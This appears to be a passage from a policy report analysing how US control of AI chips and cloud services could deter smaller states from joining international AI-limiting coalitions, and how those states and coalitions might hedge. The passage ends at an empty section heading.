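Export restrictions cost American companies business. About two weeks after the November rule took effect, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI chips, had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. Washington had aimed that rule at Chinese customers, and deliberately cutting off the members of a large coalition could cost far more.

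The administration accepted these losses to keep computing power from China, a goal it cares about more than most countries' views on AI treaties. The rule is therefore weak evidence that it would accept similar losses to keep a country out of a coalition. The final losses may also be smaller than the early figure suggests, because some delayed orders will resume if licences arrive, and American cloud companies, which are exempt in the five countries, can take over some of the rest.

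Nvidia has the most reason of any company to resist. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years lobbying to sell more chips to China, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia's top lawyer also contacted Commerce Department officials who were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that American officials suspect of smuggling. The Justice Department then took over the case. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) does not mention the contact and presents the handover as the next step after an inspection in June 2025. Nvidia could clearly reach the officials involved, but there is no proof that it changed what they did.

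Corporate influence over export policy can apparently weaken within weeks. Huang resigned in November in a scandal over his ties to Megaspeed, and Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, expected restrictions on China to come much faster without him. He was back by early December, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, still expected more restrictions.

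Companies might not oppose a threat against coalition members. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, so they have little reason to want their customers punished for joining it. But a cap on training would hurt them much more, because it would stop developers from building larger models and reduce demand for chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against such restraint, as they already do against regulation. A chipmaker that normally fights export restrictions might accept losing one country's orders if that kept a cap from spreading.

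### Competition with China for customers

The Commerce Department's statement on the November rule also promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Cutting off access works against that aim. Axios reported that Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department employee, said at a think-tank panel in June that China can offer its models, and often the infrastructure to run them, free or at a much lower cost. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Commerce Secretary, expected the June order against Anthropic's models to push much of the world, at least slightly, towards Chinese open-weight models.

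However, a supplier loses no customers if its threat works, so one that wants market share may still make a threat and hope never to carry it out. If the target joins the coalition anyway, the supplier must either give up a customer or show that it was bluffing. Governments can foresee this and may discount the threat. The supplier can reduce the problem by threatening something smaller, such as a few months' wait for the next model, which would drive few customers to China.

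Washington's goal of spreading American technology has not reliably kept it from withholding access either. The June order applied to every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries, and it came the same month the State Department was urging allies to adopt American AI.

### Too few officials

Selective licensing needs officials who can distinguish between applications, and the November rule will give them more to judge. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule does not establish how effective extra licensing would be compared with better enforcement of existing controls. There is little public evidence on how long applications now take to process.

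A shortage of officials to process applications does little to protect a coalition member from losing access, because leaving an application unanswered takes no work. The shortage does more harm to countries that comply, since their buyers wait in the same queue. Washington could therefore be slow to reward compliance even though it could punish a country quickly.

### Smuggling and resale

If buyers can get chips despite a ban, they have less reason to fear one. Most of the evidence concerns China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips probably make up almost half of the country's AI computing power.

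Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. People who know one of Megaspeed's former executives say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through other companies. That would be six times the roughly 40,000 H200 chips that Grunewald thinks have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025. Some of the 240,000 chips may also be counted in the Megaspeed figures.

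Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. All these figures describe a hidden trade, and some rest on unnamed sources. By mid-November, the Trump administration had charged only seventeen people in six investigations, over chips worth billions of dollars.

The US government's decision to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 may have allowed foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, according to Quartz (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security maintains that the licence requirement had been in place since 2023.

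A coalition member would probably get less from smuggling than Chinese companies have. A health ministry cannot easily buy servers from a smuggler, and its government would risk further penalties if Washington found out. A country that lost its supply because it joined a strict treaty would also undermine that treaty by buying smuggled chips. Such a treaty has to locate chips, and Barnett warns that smuggled ones may leave no formal records.

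Renting chips abroad is more practical. The November rule's limits on remote access would not stop a Kenyan company from renting them in a neighbouring country unless Washington extended those limits or pressed the data centre to refuse. Renting would therefore raise *a*, the share of the loss that a country can replace, mainly for customers whose data can legally leave the country.

### Policies that change

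American policy on chip exports changes often. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it "inconsistent and mercurial" and argues that the changes disrupt allies' industrial planning. The Trump administration has dropped its predecessor's country quotas, eased restrictions on sales to China and then tightened controls on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

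The purpose of even a single rule can be unclear. The administration issued the November rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, three days before he was due to meet Xi Jinping. He often makes technology threats before such meetings, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule also followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. A government in Southeast Asia could reasonably see it as a security measure, a bargaining move or a response to those embarrassing reports.

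These changes make threats less believable because the policy behind them may not last. Ian Bremmer, a political analyst, asked in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026) whether governments would want to bet on Trump policies that "might not have staying power". He was discussing the choice between American and Chinese technology, but countries considering a treaty face the same question over a longer period. A country might join, lose access for two years and regain it under the next president. That prospect reduces *L*, the size of the loss.

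It is little comfort to a government that faces an election during those two years, or to a company halfway through building a data centre. Unpredictable officials may carry out a threat that a cautious government would have abandoned as too expensive. Frequent reversals weaken Washington's promises more than its threats, since a promise of continued supply is worth little unless it lasts.

### Damage to alliances

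Cutting off an ally over a treaty would strengthen the case for buying less American technology. Chatham House already advises American partners not to base their security on AI systems they do not control. In the Lawfare article *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) argues that every visible cut-off gives partners another reason to look for other suppliers. Allies that make chipmaking equipment could also retaliate.

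So far, allies have reacted more mildly than this argument implies. After the June order, leaders in the G7 group of rich democracies reportedly discussed a special channel to restore access for trusted allies and companies. EU officials later made a similar request. They were asking for a better place in the American system while promising to depend on it less. The harm to Washington may build up over a decade as countries develop alternatives, so an administration that wants a result this year may give it little weight.

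The United States has also put at risk a service used by an institution that most of its allies support. After it sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. Microsoft first told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, but later corrected this after reports that the company had warned the court to cut him off or lose all service. The dispute concerned an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, and no member state lost service. But it is the closest known case of an American sanction endangering a treaty organisation's cloud services, and objections from allies did not prevent it.

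### What a country gains by staying out

If a government expects arbitrary cut-offs, staying out of a coalition gains it little. Singapore, for example, was a founding member of Pax Silica and helped inspect Megaspeed in 2025, but the November licence requirement still applied to it. Its home affairs ministry says that American agencies did little to help Singapore's own smuggling investigations despite repeated requests.

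Singapore has responded by negotiating. On 17 November its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the government would seek "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). At the same event she supported a "coalition of the willing" on AI risks and mentioned a recent call with Norway and Finland about reporting safety incidents. She evidently did not think Singapore had to give up this work to obtain chips. But incident reporting is a modest aim, and Singapore might be more careful about a binding treaty.

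The United Arab Emirates has a better assurance. The Trump administration has promised it continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms, and officials called the promise "ironclad" after a meeting this spring. The promise is not a law, but Chavez points out that breaking it without a good reason would make similar promises to other buyers less believable. It gives the Emirates a reason to keep the security terms, but it would give them a reason to avoid an AI treaty only if Washington made that one of the terms.

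### Chavez's rules for cut-offs

Chavez wants Washington to publish limits on its own power to cut off allies and trusted partners. It could do so only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, diverting technology to banned users, stealing model weights, a serious security breach or prohibited military use. The government would normally have to:

- say which legal power it was using, so that nobody could present the cut-off as a company's decision;
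- give notice and a chance to fix the problem, except in a narrowly defined emergency;
- try lesser steps, such as slowing a service, before stopping it completely;
- keep essential public services, such as health care, running even during a full cut-off.

If officials were worried about a particular model, as they were in June, they would have to choose the narrowest restriction that dealt with the danger.

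Washington could first write these rules into deals under its AI Exports Program. Chavez proposes later putting them into law, because an administration can quickly cancel a promise while the power to cut off a customer remains in permanent statutes. President Trump, for example, revoked President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. The United States made a firmer commitment with GPS, its satellite navigation system. It stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. Officials cannot easily do the same for cloud services, because any provider that can serve a customer can also stop serving it.

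Whether such rules would weaken leverage depends on which reasons for a cut-off they list. In the earlier example, a cut-off would do the country damage of 7 after it had replaced what it could. Suppose the country expects a 50% chance of losing access if it joins a coalition and a 30% chance if it does not. The deterrent is (0.5 − 0.3) × 7, or 1.4. If published rules do not allow cut-offs over treaty membership, those chances might fall to 10% and 5%, which would reduce the deterrent to 0.35. If the rules do list membership as a reason, the chance of a cut-off after joining might stay at 50% while the chance outside fell to 5%, and the deterrent would more than double, to 3.15.

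Chavez's own list of reasons for withholding access does not include treaty membership, so his rules would mostly weaken this kind of leverage. But the list also covers "similar damaging actions", which a hostile official could interpret broadly. Washington would also decide who counts as a trusted partner, and could end a country's protection by removing it for joining a coalition. Countries that never qualified would have no protection. A coalition's members would therefore need guarantees about both the list of reasons and their own status as trusted partners.

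### Which limits would provoke a response

A declaration without enforcement gives a supplier little reason to withhold access. The supplier would lose sales and anger allies to stop governments from sharing test results, which several of its own companies have also promised to share. The United States has continued to sign technology partnerships with countries that support such declarations. It might criticise a declaration or ask allies not to sign, but a threat to stop chip exports would be disproportionate and hard to believe.

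A ban on one military use of AI could matter more to the United States. For example, a group of states could promise never to let AI select human targets without a person's approval. The United States would care if the treaty also barred members from helping others do this, as the nuclear ban does, because allied forces share intelligence, bases and software. It might not care about a promise that covered only the members' own forces, since it could continue with its plans. The administration's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons suggests that it would resist limits on its own military.

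If an ally's laws forbid it to use certain military AI systems, the supplier's most believable threat would be to exclude the ally from those systems. Officials could explain that they cannot share a system with a partner whose laws forbid its use. A threat to cut off the same country's hospitals or banks would lack that justification and would lose the supplier more sales and goodwill.

A treaty that caps training would interfere most with the supplier's plans. The regime Barnett describes builds on the proposal by Scher and colleagues. Governments would cap training, monitor large groups of chips and track the production of new chips, and other states would verify all of this.

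The strength of Washington's response would depend on which countries joined. If ten countries without a chip industry adopted the cap, American companies could keep training at home and would lose only some foreign sites. If the members also refused to buy models that exceeded the cap, the companies would lose customers. A treaty that included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would be much more serious, because tracking chip production could restrict the hardware American developers receive. Washington might then accept losses that it would never accept in response to a declaration.

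Withholding chips would be an odd way to punish states for joining such a treaty, since members would already have promised not to train the largest models. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but can run on a single small cluster. Serving a whole country takes far more than one small cluster, and the proposed treaty would still allow people to use existing models. The threat would therefore have to target everyday AI services, where a cut-off does the most visible harm to civilians.

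A supplier that opposes limits on AI might also come to support them. Barnett thinks a restraint regime could begin with an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. If Washington backed a cap, it could use access to chips and models to press reluctant states to join. Its present opposition to international control makes this unlikely.

### Cheaper forms of pressure

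Washington would probably try other tools before it restricted access. A private warning has almost no downside, and officials can deny or withdraw it. Excluding a country from a partnership has slightly more. Tariffs raise revenue for the government, although American importers pay part of them, and the United States has already threatened them over digital taxes and the carbon price on shipping. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, even the November chip rule lists import restrictions first among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. The order proves little, but the list shows that officials see options other than withholding chips in a dispute about chips.

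A threat to cut off financial access can work before it is carried out. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to cut the Swiss bank MBaer off from the American financial system. The next day the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence, and it went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in trouble at home, and a state has far more ways to survive than a small bank, so the case is better evidence of how quickly such threats can work than of how governments would respond.

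Access is more attractive as leverage when other tools are weak. Tariffs, for example, do little to a country that sells few goods to the United States. A country whose buyers already need chip licences is also easy to pressure, because officials can delay an application without announcing a new policy. If a private warning is enough, outsiders may never learn whether it involved chips. The lack of public cut-offs over AI agreements is therefore better evidence against open punishment than against quiet pressure.

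### Which states would have most reason to believe a threat

The ratings in this table are judgements about four kinds of state, and they assume that American policy stays roughly as it was in early December 2026. They cover only threats over AI access, not threats over tariffs or military protection.

| Kind of state | What Washington could withhold | What might hold it back | How believable a threat would be |
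|---|---|---|---|
| Ally in the chip supply chain, such as Japan or the Netherlands | Early access to new models, shared military AI | The ally could reduce cooperation on chipmaking equipment | Very low over a declaration. Moderate over a military ban that disrupts joint operations, or a training cap that tracks chip production |
| Data-centre hub whose buyers need licences, such as Singapore or Malaysia | Chip licences, mainly through delay | American cloud companies also operate there | Low over a declaration. High over a training cap, but suspicion of smuggling makes any promise of supply hard to trust |
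| Large buyer with its own deal, such as the United Arab Emirates | Future chip orders for very large sites | The "ironclad" promise and Emirati investment in the United States | Low over a declaration. Moderate over a training cap, and higher if Washington adds the condition before delivery |
| Small state that mostly rents AI services, such as Barbados | New models, financing, partnership benefits | A cut-off would cost little, but the state's decision may not matter enough to Washington | Very low over a declaration. Low to moderate over a training cap, and higher if the state plans to host large data centres |

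## How a smaller state can reduce its exposure

A single government can do little to change Washington's intentions, but it can limit the damage a cut-off would do. It can keep essential services from depending on foreign AI, which lowers the loss *L*, or arrange substitutes in advance, which raises the replaceable share *a*. Both are forms of *hedging*, which means reducing the harm a supplier could do while keeping ties with it. Most hedges cost money long before any threat arrives, and the strongest take years to build.

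### Domestic data centres

If an American cloud company closes a ministry's account, the ministry could run its work in a data centre owned by a local company instead. The chips already installed there would keep working under an export ban, but the country would still have to import new chips, spare parts and much of the software, so the protection would weaken over time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 chips, just enough to meet its demand for computing. Each year, 5% of the chips fail and demand grows by 40%. After one year without imports, the 9,500 working chips meet 68% of demand. After three years, about 8,600 chips meet 31%. Most of the shortfall comes from growing demand, so a domestic data centre protects a country much better against a short cut-off than a long one.

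The European Union is far larger than most target states, but its plans give an idea of the price. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic's models, the Commission proposed a package of laws and investments to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The estimates in the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) add up to €422 billion:

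| Area | Estimated investment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €120 billion | By 2035 |
| Data centres | €200 billion, mostly private | By 2036 |
| Cloud and AI programmes, including very large AI data centres | €100 billion | About a decade |
| Open-source software | €2 billion | Seven years |

These are mostly targets for investment the EU hopes to attract, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026). The Commission had not confirmed how it would finance the package when Nolan reported on it in June.

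The EU had 12.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts less than it needed, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple that capacity in five to seven years, partly by speeding up permits. The act was still going through the legislative process on 18 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

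The EU has got further with its "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train frontier models. In July it invited bids for up to seven. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, or at least 600,000 in total if companies build all seven. Each would cost at least €4–5 billion. Bids were due by 12 November, and european.cloud (2026) expects the awards in early 2027, so the gigafactories would almost certainly come too late for a dispute next year.

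*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan relies on about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm so far, and member states must at least match it. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027. Governments will promise to buy computing time once the sites are running, rather than pay for construction directly, so the operators must raise the money first and find other customers for their remaining capacity.

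Some of those customers may be American. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the tender lets global cloud companies become major early customers, and that the sovereignty conditions may not cover the services they sell from the sites. A European hospital could then rent computing power in a European gigafactory and still depend on a company that must obey the US government.

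The chips will also be American for now, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help secure them. About €30 billion of the planned chip investment is for an advanced European factory, according to Agence Europe's *€320 billion needed over 10 years to strengthen EU’s autonomy*. But American export rules could still cover the factory's output if it used American tools or software.

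Private companies can sometimes move faster. Schwarz, a German retail group, is building a data centre for up to 100,000 AI chips without state aid and plans to finish it by the end of 2027, according to Table.Media's *Tech sovereignty package* (2026). A country like Barbados has no company that large and could not spend €4 billion on one site. More realistically, it could buy enough servers to keep a few essential services running.

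### Open-weight models on local servers

Those servers need a model that nobody abroad can turn off. A government can download an open-weight model, test it on its own work and keep a copy ready. According to the European Parliament, small language models run on ordinary computers and large ones on powerful servers. Preparing this fallback might take months, much less time than building a gigafactory.

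The substitute is weaker, but it may be only months behind, according to rough estimates from Leicht in 2025 and Shamir in 2026. That gap may barely matter to a ministry that uses AI to summarise letters, but a security agency looking for software flaws may need the latest model.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should try to match the largest American systems. She told Nolan that if the gap is only a few percentage points, closing it may not be worth the cost, and that Europe should develop smaller models that need less electricity and smaller data centres. Her argument is strongest for routine public services and weaker for tasks where an opponent can use the best model available.

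A downloaded model also becomes outdated. If Beijing restricted later releases, as it is reportedly considering, a country that relied on Chinese models would keep its current copy but fall further behind.

Joining a coalition to limit AI could make it harder for a state to fall back on open-weight models. If members turned the September appeal's call for mandatory testing into a ban on untested models, a Chinese open-weight model might be illegal when a member needed it. A stricter coalition might try to stop developers from publishing powerful weights, because nobody can recall them. That could make everyone safer but leave members with fewer substitutes. A government that relies on open-weight models should settle which ones it may keep before it joins.

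### Contracts with several suppliers

A government can also divide its work between cloud companies, but using two American providers protects it only against a technical failure or a dispute with one of them, because Washington could order both to stop serving it. To protect itself against a supplier state, the government needs providers from different countries, and the choice in Europe is limited. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European market, while all European providers together hold about 15%.

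Switching providers is also expensive. The European Commission's impact assessment lists the obstacles as proprietary formats, long contracts, charges for transferring data out and staff who know only one company's tools. European providers often match the quality of individual American services but offer fewer of them. OVHcloud, a French company, has around 80 services and Amazon has around 200, so a customer may have to combine several European suppliers to replace one American one. It is easiest to demand portable data and a right to leave before signing a contract.

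The European Central Bank already requires banks to prepare for losing access to a cloud provider by using several clouds and combining cloud services with other systems. A finance ministry could set a similar rule for tax and benefit payments, although it would have to pay for some capacity that it rarely used.

A state that chooses a local supplier can still end up depending on a foreign one if the supplier is sold. Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company, runs part of a digital identity service that 16.5 million people use to deal with the tax office and other government departments. In June the Commission's assessment cited an American company's planned takeover of Solvinity as a risk.

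The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four levels by where they run and who controls them, and require public bodies to decide which level each use needs. But according to Nolan, only around 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) concludes that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up European alternatives.

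Chavez makes the more basic objection that a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software or models and need American updates, so the US government could still interrupt it. He is right that European ownership cannot guarantee supply, but it does make a cut-off slower. The US government can order an American provider to close an account immediately, but it cannot directly order a French company to do so. If it stopped the French company's supplies, the company's existing equipment would keep running for some time.

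### Stockpiles and fallback plans

A stock of spare chips extends that time. The country in the earlier example loses 500 chips a year, so 1,000 spares would keep its data centre at full capacity for two years. The spares would not cover growth in demand, and they would become outdated in storage. It would usually be better to install the extra chips immediately, use them for work that can wait, and reassign them in an emergency.

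Large stocks of chips can create other problems. American officials worried about smuggling may find it hard to distinguish a national reserve from chips waiting for a buyer in China. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would also require members to put their reserves under monitoring.

Fallback plans for public services are cheaper. A health ministry could list the tasks that must continue without foreign AI, assign each one a local model or a manual procedure, and practise switching to these backups once a year. Staff would work more slowly during a cut-off, but patients would still get their test results. The plan has to cover the cloud service that stores the records as well as the AI model.

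Some governments have chosen to avoid certain dependencies in ways that did not require a new data centre. Finland postponed moving its election management system to the cloud after awarding the work to Amazon, and France is replacing American video-conferencing tools with open-source software.

American companies also sell protection against a cut-off. Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if Microsoft had to stop service, and Google offers a cloud that can run disconnected from outside networks. Chavez notes that such features can slow a cut-off but cannot prevent one, since an American sanctions order overrides the contract. A delay of a few weeks would still help a government that had a tested fallback, but it would help much less if the government had to start looking for a replacement.

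### Goods the supplier needs in return

A state can also make itself harder to punish without hurting the punisher. This mainly lowers *p*, the chance of losing access after joining a coalition. Leicht argues that if the great powers share their best AI only with a trusted circle, other countries will have to be indispensable and able to protect the technology from theft to get access. If the powers mainly want sales, a country needs only enough income to buy the technology.

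Shamir suggests that Europe should offer computing capacity to American developers, who are short of it. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to rent a competitor's data centre. A developer that needed European sites would have a reason to lobby against restrictions on Europe.

Hosting data centres works less well for a country that wants to join a strict treaty. If the treaty caps training, the country can no longer offer its data centres for the largest training runs, which may be what made it valuable. It could still host the chips that run models for customers. Raw materials are a safer asset. Kazakhstan's uranium, for example, would be just as useful to American reactors after Kazakhstan joined an AI treaty.

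### Hedging in Southeast Asia

Europe is investing heavily to reduce its dependence, while Southeast Asian countries have relied more on staying useful to both the United States and China. In *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026) argue that members of the regional association ASEAN can draw on both countries' technology "to a surprising degree".

Malaysia's former trade minister said the country's neutrality included access to chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. Malaysia also does 13% of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, which gives American companies a reason to keep dealing with it. A second chip supplier raises *a*, but customers would need time to adapt software written for Nvidia's hardware, and China might attach its own conditions.

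Indonesia offers land and electricity. A 360-megawatt campus on the island of Batam is due to start running 170,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2027. Firmus, an Australian company, will operate it, and Singapore-based DayOne is helping to develop it. Since the November export rule does not exempt Australian companies, any chips still to be delivered will probably need a licence. Even if the chips arrive, Firmus will decide who may use most of them unless Indonesia has negotiated a share.

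By September only two ASEAN members, Singapore and the Philippines, had joined Pax Silica. Two months later the United States imposed the new licence requirement on Singapore and on three countries that had not joined, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. It did not impose the requirement on the Philippines. A country's place in the chip trade seems to have mattered more than whether it had joined Pax Silica.

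A government that belongs to rival groups can turn to one if the other withholds benefits. This has few drawbacks at first, but they can grow quickly. In January Helberg, the head of Pax Silica, said he did not want a "purity test" for members that worked with China. By August the State Department had drafted its letter telling partners to choose, though Kazakhstan has kept both memberships so far. Two memberships would not help much if both powers disliked the same AI treaty.

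Access to two suppliers also helps little if a country lacks engineers or reliable electricity. Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers and produces about 5,000 engineering graduates a year. Indonesia had blackouts in mid-2026. For Cambodia and Laos, Wong and colleagues think building basic capacity matters far more than hedging.

### Whether denying AI hurts a state that wants less of it

A threat to withhold AI can still work against a state that wants AI limited, because most proposed limits would restrict only a small part of what people do with AI. A training cap would stop developers from building larger models, but hospitals could go on using existing ones. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would not affect a bank's fraud checks.

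The loss from a cut-off has three parts, which the earlier example can illustrate. The country's total loss was 10, and it could replace 30%, which left damage of 7. Suppose the loss consists of:

- 3 for frontier training, none of which the country can replace;
- 5 for everyday use, half of which it can replace with open-weight models and other suppliers;
- 2 for cyber defence, a quarter of which it can replace.

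The remaining damage is 3 + 2.5 + 1.5, or 7 as before. If the country joins a treaty that caps training, it gives up the first part anyway, so a later cut-off does only 4 more damage. With a 40% chance of a cut-off inside the coalition and 10% outside, the expected loss is 1.6 inside and 0.7 outside. The deterrent is the difference, 0.9, compared with 2.1 before. The lost training still counts, but it results from the treaty itself, so it belongs in *b*, the value of membership.

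The argument helps a state that hopes to train frontier models more than it helps most target states, which were never going to train one. For Barbados or Kenya, nearly all the loss is in everyday use and cyber defence, and a training cap leaves both exposed.

Everyday use of AI is the larger part of a smaller state's exposure, but it is also the easier part to replace, unless the cut-off includes cloud services. Shamir points out that companies already often choose cheaper Chinese models over the most capable American ones.

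Cyber defence is different because attackers are not bound by the coalition's rules. The Finnish politician Aura Salla argued that Europe was better off without Anthropic's restricted models because they posed security risks and lacked sufficient safeguards. Shamir replies that Europe needs such models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Both can be right, since a model that should never have been released may still be necessary for defence once somebody else has it. A treaty would eventually reduce this need if it slowed every major developer, but not if the United States or China stayed out.

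The EU's planned gigafactories could also conflict with a strict treaty. The EU wants them so that it can train frontier models without depending on the United States, but the cap that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit that training. If the EU joined, it would have to give up the purpose for which it had built much of the capacity. It could still use the chips to run existing models, which would protect its public services. A government that expects to join such a treaty should therefore plan its data centres mainly for running models.

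### Partial forms of membership

A state that cannot afford these hedges, or cannot wait for them, may look for a less provocative way to take part. This lowers *p*, but it usually lowers *b* too. If full membership is worth 1.5 to the country in the example, it stays out, because the original deterrent is 2.1. If attending as an observer is worth 0.5 and raises its chance of losing access only from 10% to 15%, the deterrent is 0.05 × 7, or 0.35, and the country attends.

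A smaller state could sign a treaty without ratifying it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it would not yet have to carry out the main obligations, but it must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. It could then see how suppliers react before deciding whether to ratify. However, it would usually have no vote among the members, and its signature would not count towards the ratifications the treaty needs to take effect. Delaying ratification may also give little protection, since the United States warned Sweden in 2017 about signing the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

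Observers have less influence than members but take on no obligations. They can attend meetings, learn what members plan and argue for changes, usually without a vote. Members, however, cannot rely on them to enforce anything. Sweden chose this option in 2019 when it decided not to sign. Japan's refusal to send even an observer in 2026 shows that some governments think attendance alone can offend an ally.

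A full member can use an interpretive declaration to say how it understands an unclear clause. A country might declare, for example, that inspectors may count the chips in a data centre but may not examine a supplier's confidential designs. This could answer a reasonable American objection without doing much harm to the treaty. However, a declaration cannot cancel an obligation. If a country tries to use one that way, it legally counts as a reservation, whatever the country calls it, and some treaties, including the nuclear ban, allow no reservations. The supplier is also free to reject the country's interpretation.

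Finally, a state can accept only the provisions that do not threaten its supply, if the treaty permits this. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has separate protocols on different weapons, and a state must accept at least two when it joins. An AI treaty could similarly put incident reporting and shared testing in one protocol, a training cap in another and a ban on buying non-compliant models in a third. Malaysia might accept only the first. It would keep its data-centre business and still help the coalition learn about dangerous models, but developers could move restricted training there. The countries with the most reason to opt out of a training cap are often those whose participation would do the most to make it effective.

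## How a coalition can protect its members

A government that hedges alone against losing access pays for all its own spare capacity and still has to deal with the supplier by itself. Members of a coalition can share the cost, and a supplier is less likely to punish a large group, but the first governments to join get little of that protection.

### A tipping point in membership

The decision rule has so far treated *p*, the chance of losing access after joining, as a fixed number. Suppose instead that it falls as the coalition grows. In the earlier example, a cut-off does damage of 7, and joining alone raises the risk of one from 10% to 40%, an extra 30 percentage points. If each further member takes one point off that extra risk, the deterrent in a coalition of *n* members is

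(0.31 − 0.01*n*) × 7

Membership is worth 1.5 to this country, so it joins only when the deterrent is lower than that.

| Members, including this country | Extra risk | Deterrent | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.10 | No |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1.75 | No |
| 9 | 0.22 | 1.54 | No |
| 10 | 0.21 | 1.47 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.77 | Yes |

The tipping point is the tenth member. If thirty countries all resemble this one, the coalition could settle at either zero members or thirty, because no government would want to join first or to leave once all the others had joined.

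In practice, governments value membership differently. Suppose six of the thirty value it at 2.5 and join whatever the others do. The seventh country would face a deterrent of 1.68, so it would stay out and the coalition would stop at six. If someone persuaded three more to join, the other 21 would follow without being persuaded. Departures can also lead to more departures. If a coalition of eleven lost two members, the remaining nine would each face a deterrent of 1.54, and those that valued membership at 1.5 would start to leave.

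The numbers are invented, and the real risk may not fall so steadily. Washington might ignore a few small states and object only once a coalition could restrict American developers, so the risk could be highest when the coalition is mid-sized. It might also punish only one member, as a warning to the others. In that case, the weakest member's risk might not fall as the coalition grew, even though the average risk would.

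China singled out Lithuania in this way in 2021, after the country let Taiwan open a de facto embassy in Vilnius. By December, Lithuanian exports to China had fallen 91% from a year earlier, according to CSIS's *What Are the Trade Contours of the European Union's Anti-coercion Instrument?* Lithuania was one of the EU's 27 members, but it had made the decision alone, and the EU had no quick way to respond. *Tough trade* (Hackenbroich, 2022) reports that China also warned companies elsewhere, such as Germany's Continental, that they would lose the Chinese market if they kept trading with Lithuanian companies, and that it left no paper trail. An AI supplier could similarly warn a cloud company not to serve a country the supplier had cut off.

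### Joining at the same time

A treaty can spare its first members some of this exposure by taking effect only when enough states have joined. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which summarises a plan from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, sets the threshold at 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Governments could show they were willing to take part without antagonising a superpower or making large sacrifices while the group was still weak. The population requirement is demanding. The EU has roughly a sixth of the world's GDP but only about 5% of its people, so it would need a very populous partner, such as India, or many smaller ones.

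A threshold delays a member's obligations but does not hide the member's intentions. The United States pressured Sweden while Sweden was still deciding whether to sign the nuclear ban, and pressured other states before the ban took effect. A published threshold also lets a supplier work out how many governments it has to dissuade. In the example, the supplier would concentrate on the seventh, eighth and ninth.

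Governments can avoid the risk of signing alone by negotiating quietly and signing on the same day. Ten that sign together each face a deterrent of 1.47, compared with 2.1 for a lone member. Each still has to trust the other nine to sign, so the agreement could say that no signature takes effect unless all ten governments sign by a set date. The September appeal already had its signatories when it was published, whereas many of the Paris Call's signatories joined later.

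Ratification is harder to synchronise because parliaments work at different speeds. Governments could hold back their ratification documents until enough were ready, then submit them together. A supplier would still have months to lobby each parliament, and the shipping votes show how few governments it may need to win over.

### Sharing chips and losses

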